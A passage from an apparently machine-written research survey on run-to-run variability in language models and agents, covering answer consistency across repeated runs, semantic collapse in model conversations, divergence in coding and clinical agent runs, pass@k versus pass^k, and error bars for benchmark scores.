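| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Humorous changes to names | 0% | 95.2% |
| Public relations | 37.3% | 92.7% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| Recognising shapes from code | 0% | 63.2% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |

The final answers agreed far more often than the texts did. GPT-4o never wrote the same text all ten times for a question about humorous names, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95% of those questions. In college mathematics, however, it changed its final answer at least once on half of the questions.

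Ten runs all agree less often than two do, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that two runs disagree half the time. If each run independently gave the usual answer with a probability of 93%, all ten would agree on about 48% of questions, and any two would agree on about 87%.

Changes to individual answers can also cancel out in the total. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 requirements three times, with a success rate close to 96% each time. The number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for 33 of the requirements and changed for the other ten. Even for the 33, the test cases themselves may have differed.

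### How fast the meaning drifts

Agreement on a multiple-choice answer doesn't show how similar the rest of the text is. Jaca and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found that the hidden states diverged abruptly at the first token that differed. The distance between sentence embeddings rose more gradually before levelling off.

This fits the idea that changing one word often leaves a sentence's meaning almost intact. But as Jaca and colleagues acknowledge, part of the smoothness comes from the measure, because a sentence embedding combines many tokens and so dilutes the effect of each one. The distance between sentences still grew, so their meanings did diverge, but more gradually than the hidden states.

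### Similar answers to open questions

Different models can give similar answers to a question that has no single right answer. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that models repeat themselves and resemble one another. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the paper's best-known example came from asking 25 models 50 times each to write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

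Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by labelling answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. 90% of the answers compared time to a river, and only 3% compared it to a weaver. The rest used many other comparisons, so the claim of two clusters is wrong, but the answers were even more alike than two equal clusters would suggest. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so this example overstates how similar the answers usually are.

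Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% of which pass 0.8. The models therefore do converge, but less than implied by the original comparison with unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of 0.11.

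Nobody has yet shown that the models' answers are more uniform than people's. People have long compared time to a river too, and neither team has a reliable set of human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample but suspected that language models had written most of it.

The prompt also affects how much the answers agree. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that their labelling model could classify.

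### Texts fed back to the model

When a program repeatedly gives a model its own output, small differences can shrink. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. After a few rounds, the texts tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini described the US Senate's filibuster rule as "a safeguard" in round 7, "a protection" in round 8 and "a safeguard" again in round 9.

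To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance d, which counts the changes of single characters that turn one text into another and scales the count so that 0 means identical. With Tᵢ for the text after round i and M for the number of rounds, they defined the degree of two-step repetition as

τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) · Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed over i from 3 to M

If every text were identical to the one two rounds earlier, τ would be 1. For English sentences, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini, and was higher for some Qwen models. A text that never changed would also score 1, so a high τ alone doesn't prove there is a cycle. But Wang and colleagues also compared every pair of rounds and found that the even rounds resembled one another, as did the odd rounds.

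A paraphrase has to differ from the text it rewrites. If a model strongly prefers two phrasings and sees only one of them, the other is its best available answer. When it paraphrases again, it returns to the first because it has no record of having used it. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the version before the current one and asked it to avoid both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

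The cycles persisted through most small disturbances. Wang and colleagues edited 5% of the text after every round. This lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words at random, and 0.62 when they swapped words. Switching between models or prompts didn't break the cycle either. Raising the temperature increased the differences between rounds, but the cycle remained until the text became nonsense.

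The cycles would probably be weaker in ordinary use, because the program generated ten paraphrases in each round and kept only the most probable one, which discards much of the variety that sampling provides. Picking one of the ten at random reduced the repetition with little loss of meaning. The experiment also followed each text separately, so it shows that a text returns to its own earlier forms, not that different texts become alike.

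Conversations between models narrow in a different way, which Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) call semantic collapse. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, they let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal, and repeated this three times for each of five models. The conversations used more and more different words, but their embeddings soon stopped moving away from the starting point. The average cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.19. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length covered a wider range, with a distance 0.14 greater.

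The contrast between words and meaning comes partly from how each is measured, because a running total of different words can never fall, while the distance from the starting point can level off or shrink. Kong and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which avoids this problem by estimating how many distinct meanings a fixed amount of text contains. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the score fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.038. This decline is small, and much smaller than the gap of 0.31 between models and people on the same score.

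Kong and colleagues then tried 13 ways to prevent the collapse, including different prompts, mixtures of models, and removing the conversation's memory. None reliably widened the range of meaning. Raising the temperature of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 0 to 2 increased its vocabulary about 36-fold, but the semantic distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Text sampled at that temperature is probably close to gibberish, and embeddings may place all gibberish in roughly the same region. In another test, reinforcement learning for variety made separate runs less alike, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. Embedding distance can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the ideas in the text.

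Conversations can collapse to different places. Two of the models drifted towards individualism and two towards collectivism, and a classifier could still tell which model had written a text late in the conversation. The collapse may also happen without conversation between models, because a single model that read only its own output showed the same slowdown.

### Constraints, length and training

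Ordinary answers don't pass through such a loop, and they can reach different conclusions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each question in MMLU-Redux, a four-option version of the MMLU test, ten times. They counted an answer as consistent if at least nine of the ten runs chose the same option. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave consistent answers to 53% to 79% of the questions. Yet each model's overall accuracy hardly changed from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

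A model's answers can vary even when it has only a few options. GPT-4o chose between four options in both the college mathematics and the humorous names tasks, but all ten runs agreed on 50% of the mathematics questions and 95% of the names questions. Its median accuracy was also lower in mathematics, at 69% compared with 91%. More generally, Atil and colleagues found that tasks with higher accuracy had more consistent answers. Answers vary least when the model gives one option a much higher probability than the others, which often happens when it can identify the right one. The river metaphor shows that one answer can also be much more probable than the others when no answer is right.

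Atil and colleagues found that both kinds of agreement fell as the median answer length rose for each of the five models. However, they didn't vary length on its own, and harder questions may produce both longer answers and less certain ones. Two results for Mixtral-8x7B hint at how much length could matter. When Atil and colleagues asked it college mathematics questions at temperature 0, all ten runs agreed on the answer to 7% of them. Pinhanez and colleagues, who stopped most of their runs after three tokens, found consistent answers to 99% of their questions, even at a temperature of 0.3. Their questions covered many subjects and their standard for consistency was slightly looser, so length explains only part of the difference.

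Long reasoning gives a model more places to take a different path. On competition mathematics, Yuan and colleagues found that the greedy accuracy of a reasoning model varied by several points when they changed the hardware, which can happen only if some final answers changed. The size of the effect depends on how hard the problem is. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that one of two independent runs is right and the other wrong is

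2 · p · (1 − p)

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two independent attempts is correct is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and 2% when p is 0.99. Long reasoning attempts therefore tend to agree on problems the model finds easy and disagree on those near the limit of its ability.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models remained highly unreliable in conversations of several turns at temperature 0, and attributes this to small differences that compound from one turn to the next.

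Reasoning can also make answers more alike. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, had Qwen3-8B choose moves in tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, eight times per position. Reasoning made the moves less varied in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model almost always repeated the same move with or without reasoning. Often, the less varied play was no better. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and strengthens that preference by arguing for the move. Many different chains of reasoning can then lead to the same move, even when other moves are just as good.

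Training affects agreement too. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Pinhanez and colleagues tested three base models alongside their post-trained versions, labelled "Instruct". The table shows the share of MMLU-Redux questions that each model in the two 8-billion-parameter pairs answered consistently.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
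|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, base | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, Instruct | 78% | 57% | 44% |

In these two pairs, the gap is widest at a temperature of 1.0. Lower temperatures hide the difference because they shift every model's probabilities toward its preferred option. For example, if a model gives two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, at least nine of ten runs will agree about 15% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.3, the preferred option's probability rises to 94% and the chance of such agreement to about 90%.

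These results suggest that post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, but they cover only three pairs of models and one kind of question. The third pair, two Granite models with 2 billion parameters, had an even wider gap, but the paper lists exactly the same figures for the Instruct model as for a larger Granite model, which may be a copying error. A base model may also be worse at giving answers in the requested format, which could make it look less consistent than it is. Larger models were more consistent, though Pinhanez and colleagues caution that they may have seen more of the test questions during training. Llama-3.3-70B, another post-trained model, answered 94% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 1.0.

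Sha and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples of good moves. Training on one optimal move per position improved the model's play, but made it almost deterministic when it used reasoning, even in positions with several optimal moves. When the examples included all the optimal moves, the model's choices stayed more varied. With reasoning, it also chose optimal moves about as often as the model trained on single moves, at least on the positions it had trained on. How much training narrows a model's answers therefore depends partly on the choice of examples.

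Kong and colleagues found that semantic collapse persisted in two models that other developers had fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests. They conclude that safety training alone doesn't explain the collapse. But those models had gone through post-training, so the test is weak evidence of how a base model would behave.

### Consistent and wrong

A model that always gives the same answer can be wrong every time. The table compares two of the models that Atil and colleagues tested on 100 college mathematics questions. The last column, the difference between the other two, shows how often a model gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

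| Model | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in all ten runs | Same wrong answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 44% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most consistent model, but its median accuracy was 38%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated its text word for word on 76% of the questions, so its answers were probably short, with little room to diverge. These figures are reliable only if the extraction program read the answers correctly.

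Agreement can still help identify the answers that a weaker model is likely to get right. Pinhanez and colleagues found that 81% of Llama-3-8B's consistent answers were right at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 59% of all its answers. The Instruct version was consistent more often, but many of its additional consistent answers were wrong. It answered 58% of questions consistently and correctly, up from 43% for Llama-3-8B, and 22% consistently but wrongly, up from 10%.

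With Llama-3.3-70B, agreement between repeated answers was almost no help in identifying correct ones. At the same temperature, the model answered 98% of the questions consistently, and 81% of those answers were right, no better than its overall accuracy. On 18% of all questions, it chose the same wrong option at least nine times out of ten. Atil and colleagues would count most of these questions as stable, and asking again would almost never reveal the mistake.

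## Agents whose runs drift apart

The runs in the last section ended when the model gave its answer. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may run dozens of commands first, and it reads the result of each one before choosing the next. If the agent chooses different commands in two runs, it may also read different results, which can make the runs diverge further. But the results can also bring the runs back together, for example when both produce the same error message.

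### The agent loop

A scaffold is a program that connects the model to its tools. The research institute Epoch AI describes a simple scaffold in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about one of its coding tests. The model takes one action, such as running a shell command, sees the output, and then takes the next action.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give this loop a notation. At step k, the model receives a context Cₖ and writes a response Gₖ, which can include reasoning and a tool call. The environment, meaning the files and programs that the tools act on, sends back a reply Rₖ. If the scaffold never deletes anything, the next context is

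Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ + Gₖ + Rₖ

where + joins texts end to end.

A flipped token in an ordinary answer affects only the text the model writes, but in an agent's run it can also change a tool call and therefore what the tool returns. If the call edits a file, the edit can change the output of later commands that depend on that file.

Suppose an agent is run twice to fix a shop program that charges the wrong tax. In run A, it edits the function that calculates the tax, and in run B, it edits the code that calls that function. After that, the same test checks different code in each run. If the edit in run B breaks the receipts, the agent will spend its next steps in that run on a bug that doesn't exist in run A.

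Suppose that, before editing anything, run A searches the code for the word "tax" and run B lists the files in a folder. Neither action changes the program. Both then run the tests and get the same failure at the same line of the same file. Both open that file, and they may do the same work from then on.

Two agent runs can return to the same work and still have different contexts, because each context contains that run's earlier steps. This difference could flip another near-tie later. Some scaffolds summarise old steps to save space, which might remove a harmless difference or create a new one. Bjarnason and colleagues excluded such scaffolds from their experiments.

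Coding agents often recover from mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of agents that work through a command line, reports that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. It also reports that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, while 37% of failed runs did so before their mistakes became impossible to repair. This doesn't prove that responding to errors caused the success, since easier tasks may also give clearer error messages. Failed runs also tended to continue for a long time, and only 18% stopped soon after their mistakes became impossible to repair.

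### A model of separation and return

A simple calculation shows how much recovery could matter. Suppose two runs are doing the same work, and at each step there is a chance q that they separate. If they never rejoin, the share of pairs that are apart after n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02 and n = 50, this is 64%.

Now suppose that separated runs rejoin with a chance r at each step. If s is the share of pairs that are apart, the share at the next step is

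s · (1 − r) + (1 − s) · q

The first term counts the separated pairs that stay apart, and the second counts the pairs that have just separated. Starting from s = 0, the share after n steps is

q / (q + r) · (1 − (1 − q − r)ⁿ)

which settles at q / (q + r). With q = 0.02 and r = 0.1, it settles at 17%.

| Steps | Runs never rejoin | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 52% | 17% |
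| 200 | 98% | 67% | 17% |

Longer tasks always separate more pairs of runs if runs that drift apart never rejoin, but if they can rejoin, task length eventually stops mattering. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation between runs to grow as tasks get longer, but whether it does depends on how rarely runs rejoin.

Real agents won't have a constant q and r. Runs often separate in their first few steps, and the chance that they come back together probably falls after an action that is hard to undo, such as sending an email. "Apart" also needs a definition, because two runs can differ in wording while doing the same thing.

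*SWE-Trail* (2026) uses a language model to compare a successful run with a failed run on the same software bug. Its instructions tell the model to ignore changes in wording, harmless reordering and equivalent ways of reading a file, and to find the earliest lasting difference relevant to the outcome. In the 44 cases where the model found one, the runs differed in their hypothesis about the bug, in how they implemented the fix or in how they checked it.

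*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a program that aligns the actions of two runs and groups the unmatched or reordered ones into spans of divergence. A span that ends before the run does would count as a return in the model above.

### 60,000 attempts to repair software

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest experiment in this section, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code and has to change the code. It solves the task only if the changed code passes every test in a set the agent hasn't seen.

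They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. That makes 60,000 runs, with about 31 tool calls per run. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. The scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal program of their own, and R2E-Gym, which has more features.

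The table gives the mean share of tasks solved and the standard deviation over the ten runs. The usual temperature is the one each model's developers suggest, which is 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
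| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread in any of the six rows. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the small increases in four rows may be due to chance.

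Rounding differences from batching and hardware can still change a token at temperature 0, and they did so early in these runs. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position at which runs first diverged, counted in tokens from the end of the prompt, was 5 at the usual temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 and 32. Both models write out reasoning before they act, so they had probably not called a tool by token 56. If so, the environment can't have caused most of these first splits, although it may have widened them afterwards.

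Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 to 15 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2's score hardly changed, perhaps because its usual temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding.

Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had opposite outcomes on the same task after a small difference in wording. The task, django-9296, was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were the same in both runs. At token 94, one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code".

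The first run then searched one file whose location it had assumed, and the second searched the whole folder. Both found the right file. The first run failed the task because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second looked more carefully at the structure of the code and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a cascade from token 94. The pair is consistent with that, but two runs can't show that the token decided the outcome. If the model solves this task about half the time after either wording, about half of all such pairs will have opposite outcomes. Testing the claim would require resampling continuations from each run's version of token 94, as Bigelow and colleagues did for forking tokens. The first run could also still have recovered after its bad edit, because running the broken file would have revealed the syntax error.

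The spread in scores gives a rough idea of how many individual tasks change between two runs. Averaged over N tasks, the last section's 2p(1 − p), the chance that one run succeeds and the other fails, equals

2 · N · σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score. With 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it comes to about 22%. So a score that moves by a point or two can hide changes in a fifth of the results. This estimate isn't in the paper, and it is only as good as the estimate of σ.

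*WatchPoint* (2026) tested whether feedback from a simulated user helps a coding agent on another set of coding tasks. The simulated user speaks only after a failed first attempt, so first attempts with and without it should have been the same. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 first attempts (11.5%) changed between pass and fail with one model, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another. In one project, the success rate went from 60% to 25%.

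Newer models also vary. *EvoWeb* (2026) gave coding agents 32 web applications to build and change, and repeated the whole test three times. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most stable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 in its grade, compared with about 0.025 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The grades of those two models differed by 0.001, which is too little to show that either was better. Three runs are too few to measure precisely how much steadier Fable 5 is.

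### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same third of the tasks every time or every task a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues use two measures to tell these cases apart. The first, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, estimates the chance that all k succeed. If there are N tasks with m runs each, and task i succeeded cᵢ times,

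pass@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) · Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction in the first formula is the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes.

For example, suppose an agent solved a task in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 56 include only successes, so the task contributes 56 / 252, or 22%, to pass^5. It contributes 100% to pass@5, because any five runs include at least three successes.

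The table below gives the results for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0. The other two rows show what the same average would be in the two extreme cases.

| | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| If the agent always solved the same tasks | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| If every task had a 34.4% chance | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

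The real agent lies between the extremes. It solved 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 47.1% in none, so the result depended on the attempt for the other 37.4%. Devstral-2 with nano-agent, at its usual temperature, solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 49.1% in all five (pass^5), so the result varied for a smaller share, 27.1%.

The largest gain from repeated attempts came at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks in one attempt and about 60% in five, a gain of 24.9 points. A user benefits only if they can tell which attempt worked. The benchmark's hidden tests identify it, but someone fixing a new bug may have no such tests.

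Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

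Some faulty tests accept only one way of writing a correct fix. For example, the tests for a problem in a tool called pylint import a function named get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

Faults like this lower scores more than they affect the comparison between runs, because the same tests grade all ten runs. If the tests reject nearly every correct fix, the task fails each time and adds nothing to the gap between pass@5 and pass^5. A faulty test could still make runs differ if one happened to pick the expected name and another didn't. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which raises scores and may make runs more alike.

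### Comparing tool calls

A pass or fail result leaves out most of what the agent did. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared the tool calls in 1,140 runs. Six commercial and open models each did 19 short office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0. The ten simulated tools, for things like email, contacts and calendars, always gave the same output for the same input, so every difference between repeated runs came from the model.

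Yagubyan used two measures. Tool sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in order. For two runs, it is

1 − (edit distance between the sequences) / (length of the longer sequence)

where the edit distance now counts changes of whole tool names instead of single characters. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

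Argument consistency compares the details of the calls at the same step. It divides the number of details the calls share by the number of distinct details across both calls. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different messages share two of four distinct details, so they score 0.5.

Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 across models and tasks, and argument consistency averaged 0.69. The agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments. Their final replies were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Argument consistency fell to 0.52 on vague tasks, such as "What should I focus on this week?", compared with 0.72 on the others.

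The agents succeeded more often when they called tools in a similar order across runs. When the similarity was at least 0.90, they completed 90.2% of runs correctly, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The consistency of the tool arguments had no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in them is harmless.

The scoring may explain part of both results. A run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so skipping a tool lowered both the similarity and the success rate. The rules also checked only key details, such as the recipient of an email, so rewording a message couldn't count as a mistake. The result is good evidence that different wording in an email doesn't matter much, but weak evidence about whether a changed dose or date does.

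Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences happened in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring those steps. But most of the tasks need only two or three calls, which leaves few later steps where runs could first diverge.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found more variety on questions that require looking up several facts. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, using tools to search for and open documents. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. On half of the questions, Llama's runs first split at the second step.

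Accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model, on questions with at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% on those with four or more. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, since hard questions lead to both more mistakes and more sequences. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between the number of sequences and accuracy was clear for Gemini 3 Pro, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude.

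Taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path. Voting fails when most of the runs make the same mistake, and on 5.5% to 10% of questions the runs were consistent but the majority answer was wrong.

### Clinical agents

A wrong detail in a tool call is more serious when the call prescribes a drug. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read patient records and write medical orders, such as blood tests or prescriptions. They ran two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, both compressed to four bits per number, on 50 tasks from the MedAgentBench benchmark. Each model did every task five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for 1,000 runs in all.

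Bellibatlu and colleagues counted only tasks in which at least one of the five runs wrote an order. They called a task divergent if its runs did not all write the same set of orders, and they noted whether the benchmark's pass or fail verdict also changed.

| Model and temperature | Tasks with an order | Orders differed | Orders differed, verdict didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
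| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 22 |

For Llama at 0.7, the orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks. In 26 tasks, some runs wrote an order and others wrote none. In 28, the written orders differed in content, such as the code for a test, a measured value or a dose. One task was to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run put both numbers under the code for the upper value, another put 118 under the code for the lower value, and a third put 77 under that same code.

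The verdict stayed the same in 22 of the 43 cases, but this doesn't mean the agent found different ways to succeed. Across both models and temperatures, there were 38 cases where the orders differed but the verdict didn't. All five runs failed in 36 of them, and in the other two the runs differed only in the label next to an identical code. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no task that an agent passed every time while changing what it ordered. They acknowledge that testing whether agents can also succeed with varying orders would take stronger models.

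An agent that usually fails can also easily get the same verdict on every run. Llama passed 18% of its runs at temperature 0.7. If each run were an independent draw at that rate, five runs would get the same verdict 37% of the time, nearly always because all five failed.

The environment gave these agents little chance to correct themselves. MedAgentBench checks that an order's text is readable as data and tells the agent that the order succeeded, without carrying it out. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses that agents had used on the benchmark's own record server. The server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. An agent that used the wrong address would still have read that its order succeeded. In terms of the model above, the missing rejection lowers r, because the agent has no reason to go back.

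### A score for the whole path

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a single number for how far two runs from the same starting point s are likely to drift apart:

U(s) = average of Σₜ γᵗ · d(aₜ, a′ₜ)

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the actions of the two runs at step t, starting from t = 0. The distance d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear, as judged by GPT-4.1. The factor γ, set to 0.8, gives later steps less weight. A second, smaller network learns to predict U from the current context, so the agent doesn't have to finish its run to get a score.

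A low score U means that the agent is very likely to choose one particular kind of action next. Actions that aren't equivalent have a distance of at least 0.5, so if U is 0.1, two runs choose different kinds of action at most 20% of the time. They therefore agree at least 80% of the time, which is possible only if one kind of action has a probability of at least 80%. This holds only as far as GPT-4.1 judges the actions correctly.

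Abichandani and colleagues then trained models to lower the divergence score. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times at temperature 0 on each of eight tasks from two benchmarks. On ToolSandbox, which covers everyday tasks such as managing a calendar, training cut the score from 0.67 to 0.32. On τ²-bench, which simulates airline customer service, the score stayed at about 0.87. On one airline task, the trained model varied less because it failed more often, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The researchers warn that training for consistency can reinforce failure.

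### Why the studies disagree

These studies seem to conflict, in large part because the researchers compared different things. Tool order was stable in Yagubyan's runs, one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' models varied its medical orders in every task, and about a fifth of the coding results probably changed from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcomes, actions and costs as separate properties, and also separates how often an agent uses each action from the order in which it uses them.

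The table compares two runs of a hypothetical agent that has to book a hotel and a flight. The first run booked the hotel, then the flight, and confirmed both.

| What the second run did differently | Similarity of tool order (Yagubyan) | Set of requests (Bellibatlu and colleagues) | Divergence score (Abichandani and colleagues) | Task result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worded a note to the hotel differently | 1 | Different | 0 or 1 | Same |
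| Booked the flight first | 0 | Same | 1.8 | Same |
| Booked the hotel for the wrong date | 1 | Different | At least 1 | Different |

The divergence score in the second row is 1 for the first step plus 0.8 for the second, because the method compares the runs step by step without realigning them. Abichandani and colleagues use this example and accept the result. In the first row, the score depends on whether GPT-4.1 labels the two notes equivalent. When the researchers checked its judgements on calls to the same tool with different arguments, they found it had labelled 94% of them contradictions.

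None of the three measures of actions matches the task result in every row. Comparing tool order misses the wrong date, and the other two measures flag harmless differences. A pass/fail verdict misses any difference that doesn't turn a pass into a fail. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Bjarnason and colleagues, instead repeats one coding task 52 times per setting and scores each finished program on a continuous scale.

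The tasks also differ in how many ways they can be done. Sending Alice an email requires finding her address and then sending the message, so almost any competent run uses the same two tools in the same order. A coding task with 31 tool calls can be done in many ways, and the agent can edit a different file in each. Yagubyan's simulated tools also never changed their outputs, whereas real tools may.

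Temperature probably matters less than the strength of the models, though no study here varied strength alone. Yagubyan's agents kept a stable order at a temperature of 1.0, while the small Llama model wrote different orders on half of its tasks at 0.05. Bellibatlu and colleagues used models that fit on a consumer GPU, and in their runs orders often went missing or went to the wrong address.

They recommend that clinical benchmarks run each task several times, report how often the orders change, and reply as a real record server would. A rejected order would then appear in the agent's next context, and the agent could resend it to the right address.

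## Benchmark scores when every run differs

An agent that solves a task on one attempt can fail it on the next, so its benchmark score changes from run to run. If a new system scores two points higher than an old one, the developer has to work out whether the new one is better or just had a lucky run. The answer depends on how much scores vary by chance. It also depends on what the developer wants to claim, because it is easier to show that a system is better on 500 particular questions than on questions of that kind in general.

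### The parts of the variation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. The model has some chance x of answering each question correctly. Its score varies because another sample of questions might be easier or harder, and because the model can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. With N questions and R answers to each, the variance of the average score is

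V_question / (N) + V_draw / (N · R)

V_question is the variance of x across the pool, and V_draw is the average of x(1 − x), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Two more terms, which are not in Miller's formula, can cover numerical differences and prompt wording:

Var(score) = V_question / N + V_draw / (N · R) + V_setup / S + V_prompt / P

S is the number of hardware and software setups the evaluator uses, and P is the number of prompt wordings. V_setup and V_prompt measure how much the whole score varies between setups and between wordings, so adding questions doesn't reduce them. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a wording that helps with algebra but hurts with geometry.

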